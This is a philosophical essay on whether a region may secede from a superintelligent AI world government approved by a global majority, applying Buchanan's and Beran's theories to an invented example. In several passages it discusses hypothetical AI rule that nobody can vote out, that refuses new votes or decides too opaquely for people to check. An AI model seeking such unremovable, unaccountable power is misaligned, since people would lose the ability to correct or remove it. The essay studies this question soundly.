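# The right of a region to secede from a superintelligent world authority approved by a global majority

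## What it would mean for a region to leave a superintelligent world authority

A group secedes when it withdraws from a political authority, along with the territory it lives on, while that authority continues to rule elsewhere. Norway seceded from Sweden in 1905, and the Baltic republics seceded from the Soviet Union in 1991. In *The morality of secession*, Christopher Wellman (2010) thinks it only a slight exaggeration to say that no philosophers wrote about secession before the 1990s, and he describes most of the later literature as a reaction to Allen Buchanan's 1991 book *Secession*.

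That literature is about states, but the case here is stranger. A majority of humanity votes to put the whole planet under a superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than people at practically any intellectual task, and the people of one region vote against it. May they leave and take their land with them? Here, "the world authority" means the AI's government, and "the founding vote" means the vote that authorized it.

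Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that no established literature deals directly with a governing role for a superintelligent system. Rost also argues that existing theories of government share an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled are roughly comparable in cognitive ability. Citizens must be able to follow what a ruler is doing to judge whether the ruler's reasons are good or whether an official has interfered arbitrarily. Buchanan, Wellman and Harry Beran, the philosophers whose theories of secession matter most here, wrote about human governments. Applying their theories to rule by an AI means extending them in ways these philosophers might reject.

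### What kind of authority this is

The closest concept to the world authority in existing writing is the "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, and Bostrom gives taxation and "territorial allocation" as examples. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart. Bostrom imagines one such machine that guarantees security and does a few other minimal jobs but is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life, while the people under it pursue aims as varied as those of citizens in a liberal democracy.

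Both powers bear on secession. An ordinary state can lose a fight with secessionists, because its army is weak or because foreign governments help the other side. A singleton cannot lose that way, by definition, and borders are among the things it controls. So a region would get out only if the authority let it, and the argument is over whether the authority would do wrong by refusing. (Whether a region could be truly independent next to an agency with such powers is a further difficulty.)

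*AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought research note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes one way a single agency could come to rule everyone. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly everything people can, and the note assumes that developers can make it follow the aims they set. The first project to build an AGI must then decide whose aims it will follow, and the obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say. The board would control the AGI and the systems the project builds later. If there is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress becomes so fast that the project reaches superintelligence well ahead of everyone else, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and stop rivals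 from building their own superintelligence. It could still hand power back to others, but only if it chose to.

MacAskill and Hadshar present this as work in progress, and the argument depends on the explosion being large enough. Competitors might catch up, or other countries might threaten war or withhold parts needed for making chips until they got access to the model. In this scenario, unlike the founding vote, people on a board hold the power and use AI as their instrument, and humanity at large never votes. MacAskill and Hadshar even think, tentatively, that the prospect of a world government favours putting the project under a coalition of democracies rather than a global democracy, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. So the note makes a single world authority easier to take seriously, but it doesn't support the idea that an AI would rule or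 that a majority would have asked for it. Two of its proposals are relevant to dissenters. It recommends that the founding arrangement be explicitly interim, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, and that countries outside the project get credible reassurance that nobody will violate their sovereignty.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should pass most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect on morality, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. In an interview with Forethought, Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, discussed elected AI representatives as one political form a handoff might take, and whether humans should be able to take back control afterwards. The UK Prime Minister's Office takes the opposite position in *We need to draw a line in the sand*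 (2026), which calls for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

### An invented example

Suppose everyone on Earth votes on whether a superintelligent AI should govern the planet, and 60% vote yes. In one region of 40 million people, 70% vote no, but a district of 2 million people within that region votes 75% yes. The AI takes office everywhere, including in that region. It governs well and respects basic rights.

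That means 28 million people in the region oppose the AI and 12 million support it. The district has 1.5 million of the supporters and half a million of the opponents. If the world has about eight billion people, the region has one in 200 of them. Removing its votes would leave the worldwide yes share slightly above 60%, so the region's departure would not undo the result for anyone else.

The example assumes full turnout so that nobody can dismiss either majority as an accident of who stayed home. It also assumes that the AI governs well, because if it were massacring the region's people, nearly every theorist of secession would let them leave. The region's majority can complain only that they are ruled in a way they voted against. But 12 million of their neighbours voted for the AI, and secession would remove those people from the government they chose.

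### Leaving with the land

In *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, a review essay on Buchanan's book, John Tomasi explains how Buchanan distinguishes secession from other ways of defying a government. A revolutionary wants to overthrow the government or force basic changes in the system. A secessionist can leave the government in place and wants only to reduce the territory it rules. In the invented example, revolutionaries from the region would try to remove the AI for all of humanity, against the wishes of the 60%. Secessionists would leave it in office over the remainder, meaning the territory and people still under the original authority after the region leaves.

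Emigration also leaves the government in place, but secession always involves a claim to territory and moves the border. A family that moves from Estonia to Finland doesn't claim any part of Estonia.

The common reply that unhappy citizens are free to emigrate doesn't work under a world authority, because every place on Earth has the same ruler. Bostrom notes that some people can leave a bad state for a better one, a safeguard that disappears under a singleton. Opponents of the authority could move from the region to another province, perhaps a very different one, but the same AI would govern them there. This seems to make their claim to leave with the land stronger than it would be in an ordinary state. It doesn't settle whose land it is, though, and the 12 million supporters live there too.

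A farmer in the region who declares on her own that the AI has no authority over her or her fields is not seceding, whether or not her refusal is justified, because secession as defined at the start is something a group does. Buchanan calls such people "individual independents" and keeps the word "secessionist" for groups. He argues that the decision a seceding person takes part in can't be described without mentioning the group. Tomasi finds this unconvincing. Marriage also takes more than one person, yet people marry by using their individual rights, without any group right to marriage. On that view, a secession could be millions of people exercising their individual rights on the same day.

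Buchanan distinguishes secession at the edge of a state from "hole-of-the-donut" secession, where the remaining state completely surrounds the departing territory. A region that left a world authority would always be surrounded, even if it had a coastline, because the authority would govern the sea as well. It also could not join a friendly neighbour, as some seceding regions have tried to do, because it would have no neighbour except the authority.

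### With or without agreement, and what sort of right

Norway negotiated its departure from its union with Sweden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* classes that as consensual secession, along with departures that follow a constitutional procedure, such as the one Canada's Supreme Court has outlined for Quebec. Unilateral secession happens without either the authority's agreement or a constitutional procedure. Croatia seceded from Yugoslavia this way in the early 1990s, and its declaration of independence set off a war. If the AI agreed to let the region go, the only people with much of a grievance would be those in the region who supported the AI's authority. The hard case is one where the AI refuses and the terms of the founding vote provided no way to leave.

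A "right" to secede unilaterally can mean either a permission or a stronger claim-right. Two strangers who spot the same coin on the pavement each have permission to pick it up, and neither has to hold back for the other. The owner of a coat has a claim-right, which puts everyone else under a duty to leave the coat alone. If a region had only a permission to secede, it would do nothing wrong by declaring independence, but the authority might also do nothing wrong by stopping it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers writing on secession rarely draw this distinction, and when they appeal to intuitions about imaginary cases, it is often unclear which kind of right the intuitions support. A superintelligent world authority could always stop the region, so a permission alone would be useless in practice, and only a claim-right would help. Since there would be no other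 states, the duty not to interfere would fall on the AI and the people still living under it.

A claim-right can also be absolute or pro tanto. A pro tanto right holds unless a weightier consideration defeats it, just as a promise to meet a friend for lunch gives way when a child needs to go to hospital. An absolute right to secede would oblige everyone to stand aside even if the new border brought on a war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that as implausible and interprets all the main theorists as defending pro tanto rights. A pro tanto right still puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to stop the region, because they have to name the consideration that outweighs its claim.

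The right to secede is also separate from the right to use force. A group can have a right to leave without being justified in fighting for it, and a state may be wrong to use force even against a group that has no right to leave. Fighting would be hopeless for the region in the example, so the question that matters is whether the AI may use force. Even if the 40 million turn out to have no right to secede, the AI would need further justification to hold them by force.

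### The theories

Theories of unilateral secession disagree about what gives a group the right to secede. Remedial-right-only (or remedial) theories, of which Buchanan's is the best known, treat secession rather like revolution, as a last resort against serious injustice. Choice theories, also called plebiscitary theories, allow a majority in a territory to secede because it chooses to, provided it can run a working government. *Choice Theories of Secession* (Speetzen and Wellman 2016) describes this as the view that some groups may secede "at their own discretion", whether or not anyone has wronged them. Beran and Wellman are both choice theorists, but they argue for the view differently. Nationalist theories do not require injustice either, but they limit the right to nations, meaning groups with a common culture, language or history. The nineteenth-century nationalist Giuseppe Mazzini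 wanted a state for every nation. David Miller, a more cautious modern defender, says nations have a "strong claim" to a state but does not call it a right.

Remedial and choice theories give different answers in the invented example, since the region has made its choice and has suffered no obvious injustice. Nationalist theories can be set aside because opposition to rule by an AI need not follow national lines. The 28 million might belong to six nations, or make up half of one, and share only an objection to being governed by a machine. A nationalist theory gives them a right to secede only if they are a nation, and they would have the same right against a world government of human beings. If a real vote did split along national lines, the region would have a nationalist argument as well.

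Another argument for secession, based on being a permanent minority, fits the region rather well. People who lose a vote in a democracy can usually hope to win the next one, but a permanent minority cannot, because it disagrees with the rest about something as basic as what the state is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a possible ground for secession but notes that no one has worked it out in as much detail as the other theories. The fullest treatment it finds is by the political philosopher Anna Stilz, who thinks that persistently alienated minorities deserve some institutional response. In her view, that usually means more autonomy, or self-government in some matters inside the larger state, and rarely means separation unless the minority has also suffered injustice.

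## Buchanan's view that only injustice gives a right to secede

On Buchanan's theory, a group has a unilateral right to secede only when it suffers serious injustice and has no other remedy. The region in the invented example probably has to stay, because the AI hasn't massacred anyone or broken a promise, and the 28 million opponents' dislike of their ruler is not grounds for unilateral secession.

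That is hard to tell 28 million people. Buchanan's argument for it starts with what gives any state a claim to land.

### Why injustice would move a border

Mistreating people doesn't usually give them a right to the wrongdoer's property. A company that cheats its customers owes them money, but they don't become its owners. So Buchanan has to explain why a state that abuses a group should lose the territory where the group lives, rather than owe the group better treatment and compensation.

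Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, argues that everyone has a duty to help ensure that all people have access to institutions that protect their basic human rights, unless doing so would be too great a burden. If someone could prevent a murder by signalling to a nearby policeman, at no risk or inconvenience, and didn't bother, they could hardly claim to respect the victim as an equal. Buchanan concludes that helping is a matter of justice rather than charity, and that nobody has a right to refuse something so basic. Protecting rights requires an agency that makes and enforces law across a territory without rivals. An agency that does this decently therefore wrongs nobody just by ruling them, even if they never agreed to it.

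As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reasoning, a state's claim to territory also rests on providing justice to the people who live there. If the state persistently commits grave injustices against one group, and the group can't get justice any other way, the state loses its claim to the part of its territory where the group lives, and the group can set up its own government there. On this view, a state doesn't lose its claim merely by being distant or unpopular.

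The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that without an account like this, remedial theorists would arbitrarily favour existing borders, because they would require secessionists to justify their claim to the land without requiring the same of the state.

### What counts as a grave enough injustice

In his 2004 book, *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination*, Buchanan accepts three grounds for unilateral secession. The first is large-scale and persistent violation of basic human rights, with genocide as the extreme case. Seymour (2007), in *Secession as a Remedial Right*, gives the Kurds of northern Iraq as an example. The second is unjust annexation, as with the Baltic republics. Here the claim to territory is easy to justify, because the group is only taking back what it used to have. It is harder to justify when the annexation happened long ago. Buchanan raised this problem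 in his 1991 book, where he asked whether there is a "moral statute of limitations" on how far back in history a group may go. The third ground is a state's persistent breach of an agreement that gave a minority some self-government. The usual example is Slobodan Milošević's destruction of Kosovo's autonomy in 1989. According to Seymour, Buchanan added this ground only in his later work.

Buchanan's list of grounds has changed in other ways too. The 1991 book also allowed secession to preserve a culture, but only where neither the state nor a third party had a valid claim to the land. In *Federalism, Secession, and the Morality of Inclusion*, Buchanan says he has argued elsewhere that international law should accept "discriminatory redistribution" as a ground, at least on its face. This is economic policy that systematically benefits one region at another's expense without a moral justification.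 It isn't among the three grounds in the 2004 book. In a 2021 communication reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchanan considered adding a state's refusal to negotiate over autonomy with a group that has a reasonable claim to it.

Secession has to be a last resort, so a group with one of these grounds must first have sought a remedy inside the state and failed to get one. Even then the right is only pro tanto, and gives way if leaving would cause worse injustice.

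Much of the case for such a strict rule rests on the incentives it gives governments. Under Buchanan's rule, a state that treats its people justly can't lose territory against its will and can expect other states to support its borders. A state that abuses a minority risks losing that protection. The rule also lets a government grant limited self-government without worrying that this will lead to its break-up.

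Buchanan also worries that people will secede to stop subsidising poorer fellow citizens. He thinks at least some secessionists wanted this when Katanga broke away from Congo, Biafra from Nigeria and Slovenia from Yugoslavia. If people have obligations to their fellow citizens whether or not they profit from them, being better off alone doesn't justify leaving. The opponents in the invented example have a different motive, since they object to being governed by a machine. But a rich region could also vote no to avoid subsidising poorer people, and nobody could tell its motive from the ballots.

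### Would it work as a rule for everyone?

Buchanan would distrust any argument that rested on the invented example alone. In notes to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on secession, he rejects the idea that intuitions about imaginary cases can show whether states should stand aside when a group tries to leave. *Institutional Morality and the Principle of National Self-Determination*, a critical study of his method, explains his reasoning. A claim-right to secede is a right to create a legitimate state, and international law defines what counts as one. Buchanan therefore asks what would happen if international institutions adopted the right as a general rule.

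His 1997 paper, "Theories of Secession", proposed four tests for such a rule. The first, which he calls minimal realism, is that the rule should have a significant prospect of eventually being adopted through the process that actually makes international law. The rule should also be consistent with the morally progressive principles already in that law, avoid creating perverse incentives, and have a moral basis that people from very different cultures can accept. The 2004 book has five tests, one of which requires a convincing theory of territorial claims, and no longer mentions minimal realism.

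Buchanan thinks choice theories do badly on these tests. States make international law, and they are unlikely to adopt a rule that would let any regional majority break them up. He doesn't attribute their reluctance to self-interest alone, because a legitimate state also looks after its territory for future citizens. And a majority's wish to leave doesn't show that a just state has lost its claim to the land.

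Buchanan also argues that international law would create perverse incentives if it allowed any province in a federation to secede after winning a vote. He predicts that centralised states would then refuse to become federal, and that existing federations would restrict migration so that a minority couldn't become a majority in any province. Groups that wanted independence would have a reason to crowd into one province, push out the people already there and then call a vote. Something close to this happened in Kansas before the American Civil War, when the prospect of a vote on slavery led both sides to try to drive each other out of the territory.

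Theories that give nations a right to secede face the same tests, and their defenders have objected. *Institutional Morality and the Principle of National Self-Determination* reports that Kai Nielsen dismisses minimal realism as realpolitik, and that Margaret Moore points out that rights for slaves and women once had no realistic prospect of adoption either. The paper argues that bad incentives are the fault of whoever acts on them. If conservatives respond to gay-rights activism by passing harsher laws, that doesn't make the activists wrong about their rights. Wellman, who defends choice theory, also thinks Buchanan overestimates the case against changing international law.

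Moore's reply seems decisive against minimal realism as a test of what is right. The point about blame is less convincing, because a law that predictably leads governments to suppress minorities may be bad even if only the governments are to blame. But that is an argument about what to legislate, and a group could still have a moral right that it would be unwise to write into a treaty.

Buchanan designed these tests for a world of many states, and they give odd results when extended to a world with only one government. The AI would be the only lawmaker, so a right to secede would meet the test of minimal realism only if the AI was likely to adopt it. A stubborn ruler could then defeat the right by refusing to adopt it, which can't be what Buchanan had in mind.

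But the Kansas problem would remain. If another region, with 10 million people, voted 55% yes, it would have 5.5 million supporters of the AI and 4.5 million opponents. Slightly more than a million opponents moving in from elsewhere would flip the majority. With over three billion no voters in the world, that wouldn't take much organising.

Buchanan's latest work could strengthen the region's case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now holds that whether a group has a moral right to secede depends partly on how well existing institutions can limit the harm secession causes. Most of his examples of harm come from places like Yugoslavia, where secession led to massacres and mass displacement. An AI that could keep the peace everywhere might limit the harm better than any institution he has studied, which would leave less reason to hold the region to the strict list.

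### International law as it stands

On the usual reading, international law today is even stricter than Buchanan's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a legal right to unilateral secession only for groups under colonial domination, unlawful foreign occupation or an apartheid-like regime, and calls this limit arbitrary because other injustices can be just as bad. Several major documents also mention a right of self-determination for "all peoples", which sounds far broader, but governments have mostly not wanted to read it that way. In 1970 U Thant, then UN Secretary-General, said that the UN had never accepted the secession of part of a member state and that he believed it never would (quoted in Day 2012, *The Remedial Right of Secession in International Law*). Bangladesh declared independence from Pakistan the following year, and the UN admitted it in 1974.

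Seymour thinks the law allows secession in more cases than this. He reads the UN's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states as allowing it in response to systematic human rights violations, unfair representation, or denial of "internal self-determination", meaning a people's right to run its own affairs within a larger state. His later paper, *Internal Self-Determination and Secession* (2011), finds the same pattern in UN documents generally. This reading is contestable because the declaration never says that such groups may secede. It protects the territory of states whose governments represent the whole people without distinction of race, creed or colour, and Seymour has to infer that other states lose the protection.

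His appeal to what lawyers call the effectivity principle is stronger. Many unilateral secessions are neither legal nor illegal. If a nation declares independence after a democratic decision, controls its territory and gets recognition from other states, international law comes to treat it as sovereign.

None of this would be much help to a region under a world authority. The AI isn't a colonial power in the ordinary sense, and it doesn't single out a race for worse treatment. To use the effectivity principle, the region would need control of its territory, which the AI has, and recognition by other states, which no longer exist. International law is mostly law between states, so unless the terms of the founding vote kept some of it in force, the region could appeal only to the moral argument.

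### A ruler that gives no grounds

Buchanan never considered rule by an AI, but his list is easy to apply to one. The human rights ground fails because the AI respects basic rights everywhere, including in the region. The annexation ground depends on whether the founding vote could validly transfer land whose inhabitants voted no.

The autonomy ground also fails, because the AI never agreed to give the region any self-government and so has no agreement to break. This has the strange result that a ruler could apparently protect itself by promising nothing. If the AI had agreed to let the region run its own courts and schools and then persistently overrode that agreement, the region would have a stronger case for seceding than if the AI had refused from the start.

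Buchanan's 2021 suggestion would close most of this gap. If the region has a reasonable claim to autonomy and the AI refuses to discuss it, that refusal might count as a ground for secession. The AI could avoid this by negotiating in good faith, though that would not settle whether self-government inside the order is an adequate substitute for independence. The two sides could also disagree about what counts as a "reasonable claim". The region might say that a 70% vote against the authority gives it one, and the AI might answer that losing a vote is not a grievance.

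Human governments facing secessionist movements have often committed injustices in the past, so in practice remedial theory gives many groups at least an arguable case for secession. A competent AI might never give anyone such a case. The right to secede would still exist, but nobody would ever qualify for it. Buchanan could accept this result, because he treats secession as a remedy for injustice, and people have little need for a remedy if they are never wronged.

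People might also be unable to tell whether they have a case, which is more troubling. Rost's worry about rulers far more intelligent than their subjects applies here. A group that wants to secede on remedial grounds has to show that the ruler has wronged it. If the AI's decisions are too complicated for anyone in the region to follow, the AI could discriminate against them for years without leaving evidence they could use. For Buchanan's theory to work, someone other than the AI must be able to check whether it has wronged the region.

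### Approved once and impossible to remove

Buchanan's 2002 paper sets three basic conditions for legitimacy, by which he means moral justification for holding political power. The ruler must do a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone it rules, must respect those rights while doing so, and must not have taken power by wrongly deposing a legitimate ruler. These conditions are enough where people have no means of holding a proper vote, for instance after a state has collapsed. Where they do have the means, the ruler also needs democratic authorization, because without it there is no good answer to why some people should hold power over their equals.

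The founding vote strengthens the AI's claim to authority, because everyone took part and a majority approved. But it also shows that a worldwide vote is possible, so the AI presumably can't refuse to hold another on the grounds that it would be impractical.

Buchanan thinks citizens should have an equal say over who holds power and what the most fundamental laws are, though he admits that no democratic theory has yet fully explained what an "equal say" requires. He doesn't discuss an AI ruler that no later vote can remove, but his argument seems to count against one. The founding vote let citizens decide who holds power only once, and it let them decide the fundamental laws only if the ballot included a constitution that the AI can't rewrite.

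Buchanan also describes governments as agents that the people choose to act on their behalf. If nobody can dismiss the world authority, it is hard to distinguish from a master. Thirty years after the founding vote, nobody under thirty will have had a say in choosing it.

The wording of the ballot could also matter. Arguing against theories that base legitimacy on consent, Buchanan says it would be irrational to agree to someone's supremacy "for wholly unspecified purposes", and he compares total submission to agreeing to become a slave. His point is about consent rather than elections, but a ballot with only the question "Should the AI govern?" and no limits on the AI's powers seems open to the same objection.

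Buchanan rejects the argument that nobody needs a vote if the laws are excellent and protect everyone's rights equally. The AI's defenders could make this argument, though Buchanan was writing about human governments. If equal respect should shape what the laws contain, he asks, why shouldn't it also shape how they are made and who enforces them?

Buchanan's own answer assumes that democracies can make laws that protect everyone's basic interests, so giving people an equal say doesn't leave them less protected. A superintelligent ruler might undermine that assumption. If an equal say did leave people less protected, a democrat would have to argue that it is worth having anyway, and Buchanan calls that premise the more problematic one. Among human governments he can mostly avoid it. But if the AI prevented a million deaths a year that an elected government would fail to prevent, the case for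 voting would depend on the premise he was reluctant to defend. He also requires democratic authorization only where people can get it without excessive risk to basic rights, and the AI's supporters could say that letting voters dismiss it would be such a risk.

So an AI that nobody can vote out probably falls short of what Buchanan calls full legitimacy, unless it protects people so much better than an elected government that he would have to reconsider requiring democratic authorization. This does little to support the region's secession, because the AI lacks that authorization everywhere and the natural remedy is another worldwide vote. Buchanan's argument gives the region's people a right to take part in that vote, but no right to the result they want. If nobody has changed their mind, the AI wins again by 60% to 40%, and the region remains under its rule, now with renewed authorization.

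The region's case improves if the AI refuses ever to hold another vote. The three grounds for secession in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* don't include being shut out of elections. But *Institutional Morality and the Principle of National Self-Determination* summarises Buchanan's theory of territory as saying that a state earns the right to keep its land intact by protecting human rights, democracy and justice. An AI that permanently abolished voting would have stopped protecting democracy. If every peaceful attempt to restore it failed, secession would start to look like a last resort against a real injustice. A follower of Buchanan could reach that conclusion by counting an equal say among the basic human rights, although Buchanan hasn't drawn it himself.

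### Is the list too short?

Some critics agree that only injustice gives a right to secede but argue that Buchanan leaves out some injustices. Seymour would add the denial of internal self-determination. In his view, every people has a right to develop economically, socially and culturally and to determine its political status within the larger state. If the state denies a people this right, he holds, it commits an injustice, and the people may secede.

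Seymour defends this by applying Buchanan's own tests to his theory. Buchanan lets any kind of cultural group secede if it suffers enough, including religious or immigrant groups, and Seymour doubts that states would ever agree to that. He also thinks it would cause instability, since governments violate rights in hundreds of places. He adds that peoples whose grievances aren't on Buchanan's list might decide that the law won't help them and turn to violence. And he finds Buchanan's focus on individual rights too Western to win acceptance everywhere.

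Some of this is fair, but the point about instability is weaker than it sounds. Seymour keeps human rights violations as a ground for secession, so peoples in most of those hundreds of places could secede on his theory too. His theory gives the right to fewer kinds of group than Buchanan's but gives each of them more grounds for using it, and it isn't clear which theory would produce more secessions. Defenders of Buchanan can also say, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that a strict rule on unilateral secession is compatible with generous rights to self-government inside the state. Buchanan and Seymour disagree about what happens when a state refuses to grant those rights, though Buchanan's 2021 suggestion brings him close to Seymour on that.

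Josep Costa and Alan Patten propose a different addition. They would let a national minority secede if the state fails to give it equal recognition, meaning the same standing in the state's institutions as the larger national group. A state could respect every individual's rights and still deny a minority equal recognition, for instance by basing all its institutions on the majority's language and traditions.

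Neither amendment helps the invented region much, because Seymour gives the right to peoples, Costa and Patten give it to national minorities, and the 28 million opponents may not be either. If they are a people, Seymour's amendment could help them a great deal, because an AI that runs everything leaves them no political status of their own to determine.

Amandine Catala has made a more radical objection. In *Secession and Annexation*, she says a theory of secession has to explain why one party rather than another has a valid claim to the disputed territory. In a 2013 article, she argued that remedial theories try to do this but fail because their account is arbitrary and inconsistent. Fixing it would require a broader conception of justice, which she thinks these theories already rely on implicitly. If she is right, remedial theory isn't really a separate kind of theory.

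The objection might start from Buchanan's annexation ground. Suppose a large country seizes a small one and then governs it perfectly, with full rights for everyone. Buchanan would still let the small country secede, and the obvious injustice it suffers is that its people have lost their self-government. If taking self-government away is a grave injustice, it seems arbitrary to say that withholding it from people who never had it is no injustice at all. But if withholding it counts as an injustice, a remedial theorist will end up allowing many of the same groups to secede as a nationalist or a choice theorist would.

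Buchanan's defenders can reasonably reply that calling a theory of secession "remedial" is useful only if people can recognise the injustices it lists without first deciding who has a right to secede. Otherwise, anyone could make any theory remedial by calling it unjust to deny people whatever the theory says they should have. A nationalist, for example, could say that every nation without a state is a victim. Genocide and broken treaties easily meet this requirement, and annexation mostly does too, since it involves taking territory from a state that had a valid claim to it.

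This reply keeps remedial theory distinct, but it doesn't show that the list of injustices is complete. People in the region could argue that ruling 28 million people after they voted against it is itself an injustice, however well the AI treats them. Buchanan denies this because he thinks a government doesn't need their consent to be legitimate.

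## Beran's view that a region may leave because authority rests on consent

Harry Beran thinks a government needs its people's consent and a region can refuse it. In "A Liberal Theory of Secession" (1984), the Australian philosopher argued that a state should let any territorially concentrated group leave if the group wants to and if leaving is morally and practically possible, even if nobody has wronged the group. If this is right, the 28 million opponents in the invented example have a good case for taking their region out of the world authority, but the district of 2 million has just as good a case for leaving them.

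### From personal choice to a border

Beran starts from the liberal assumption that normal adults can run their own lives, and infers that they have a right to do so. They may choose whom to marry and whom to work for, and he sees no reason to make politics an exception. In a passage from his 1987 book on consent, quoted in Newdick's *Power and Consent*, he concludes that nobody can have authority over a normal adult without that adult's consent.

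On Beran's view, only the consent of people alive now counts. Pavlović (2022) explains in *Examining Normative and Applicable Aspects of the Plebiscitary Theory of Secession* that, on this view, people have no reason to stay in a state just because their ancestors joined it. So even a region that voted unanimously for the AI could reconsider thirty years later.

So far the argument would let every person leave separately. According to Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, Beran mentions that a single person or family might secede but doesn't think the possibility worth exploring. He instead lets a group living together on a territory secede if a majority decides to. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn, in *Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation*, point out that this step leaves the right with each individual but lets only a group use it, and that members who disagree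 have to go along.

Beran also has an argument about majority rule itself. When citizens lose a vote on taxes they usually pay up, because they accept that they belong to the body that voted. But a majority can't settle by voting who belongs to that body, since people who deny that they belong also deny that its votes bind them. For Beran, legitimate majority rule presupposes that people are in the same political unit willingly. Applied to the founding vote, this means that 60% of humanity could not decide for the region unless the region already accepted humanity as a single electorate. (Perhaps its people accepted that by taking part, but that depends on whether voting amounts to consent.)

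Beran's argument also needs a premise about land, because a right to leave a state doesn't by itself include a right to take territory. Freeman (1999), in *The right to self-determination in international politics*, reports Beran's view that people who have a right to the property they occupy may change which government is sovereign over it. Beran says they might have that right because the land is their traditional homeland, or because their community acquired it justly and needs it to survive. He adds that everyone is entitled to a fair share of the Earth's habitable territory. Freeman objects that Beran never explains how these reasons fit together, and calls this part of the theory confused. One difficulty is that the invented region is the homeland of the 12 million supporters as much as of the 28 million opponents, so it isn't clear why the larger group may take all of it.

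Webb (2006), in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, attacks Beran's starting point instead, arguing that people have many duties they never agreed to. Parents can't end their duties to a child by withdrawing consent, and a doctor's duty to a patient comes from the patient's vulnerability. Buchanan's duty to help protect everyone's basic rights is of the same kind. Beran could accept that duty and still defend the region's right to leave, because its people could do their part by running good courts and police of their own. Buchanan would have to show that the duty requires obeying the AI in particular, which is easier to argue if the AI protects people far better than anyone else could.

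### Voting again in smaller areas

Once the region has left, 12 million people who voted for the AI live in a state they didn't choose. Beran would let them vote too. In a 1998 paper that Graíño Ferrer and Kühn quote, he writes that "the right of a smaller community always overrides the right of the larger community" when the two disagree about borders. By this rule, the region's vote overrides humanity's founding vote, and a district's vote overrides the region's. This is recursive secession, in which a smaller area secedes from a region that has itself seceded.

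The effect can be seen by counting the region's people who live under a government they don't want. There are 28 million while the AI rules the whole region, and 12 million if the region leaves. If the district, with 1.5 million supporters of the AI and half a million opponents, then votes to rejoin it, the total falls to 11 million, made up of the 10.5 million supporters still in the region and the half million opponents in the district. If a town of 100,000 inside the district then votes by 60% to return to the region, the total drops by another 20,000.

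Each move lowers the total by the difference between the majority and the minority in the area that moves. This is why Beran says that repeated voting maximises the number of people who live in political association with others who want it too. It also means that areas can't keep moving for ever unless people change their minds, because the total can't keep falling. But the total won't reach zero while people with different views live on the same street.

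The count assumes that everyone who voted against the AI would rather live in an independent region. Some might dislike the AI but dislike isolation more. If 30% of the 28 million felt that way, only 19.6 million of the region's 40 million people would vote to leave, and the secession would fail. Beran's theory requires majority support for leaving, which the founding vote didn't measure.

Someone also has to decide which area votes. In his 1987 book, Beran lets the separatists choose the territory, provided they can then win a majority in it. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings remarked in 1956 that the people can't decide until someone decides who the people are. Beran replies that repeated voting always gives a definite result. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn side with Jennings, because someone must draw a boundary before any vote.

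Beran's reply does work against a badly drawn map. If the region's government drew the district too widely, adding 2.2 million neighbours, 80% of whom had voted against the AI, the AI's supporters would have 1.94 million votes out of 4.2 million and would lose. They could then demand another vote within the narrower boundary and win it. But voting can't settle whether this process stops at the district, the town or the street.

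When Catalan nationalists claimed a "right to decide" whether to leave Spain, their opponents satirized the claim by inventing Tabarnia, a region around Barcelona and Tarragona that would leave Catalonia in turn. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn use Tabarnia to test whether the separatists really rely on free association. Anyone who demands a vote for Catalonia but refuses one to Tabarnia has to explain why Catalonia is special, and the explanation will probably be nationalist. The same test applies to a region seceding from the AI's authority. If the region rejected a district's vote to leave on the grounds that the region is one people, it would give up Beran's argument, and the AI could answer that humanity is one people as well.

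### Beran's conditions

In the 1984 paper, Beran lists circumstances that could justify refusing a majority that wants to secede. The group may be too small to take on the basic responsibilities of a state. It may be unwilling to let its own subgroups secede, or may want to oppress a subgroup that cannot secede. Its departure may create an enclave. Its land may be militarily or economically essential to the existing state, or hold a disproportionate share of the state's resources.

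The region is large enough to secede, since most existing countries have fewer than 40 million people. The district is much smaller, but it wants to join a larger authority rather than govern itself, which Webb calls irredentism. For that, it needs the AI to take it back.

To meet the condition about subgroups, the region has to let the district go, however inconvenient the new border. If the region's leaders wrote a constitution declaring the new state indivisible, they would weaken their own claim to leave. Before they left, the AI could reasonably ask them to commit to letting such districts go.

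The condition against oppression protects the 10.5 million supporters who remain after the district leaves. Freeman interprets Beran as requiring the new state to respect the human rights of everyone who lives there. Outvoting the supporters isn't oppression, but barring them from public office would be. A ban on using the AI's services is a harder case. The AI might offer better medical diagnosis from across the border than any local doctor could, and the region might forbid its citizens to consult it. Many opponents might see the ban as the whole point of independence, but it would deny a supporter with cancer the better diagnosis. Lister argues that some leading theories of secession would make population transfers almost inevitable in practice, even if they don't call for them. Beran's condition would forbid the region to drive the supporters out, but many might still decide that they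 had better leave.

With one two-hundredth of the world's population, the region probably isn't economically essential. Military importance usually means defence against other states, and a world authority would have no other states to defend against unless the region seceded and became one. The exception would be a region that housed most of the AI's data centres or chip factories. Even then, the authority might depend on the region only until the AI built replacements elsewhere, which would be a better reason to delay secession than to refuse it permanently.

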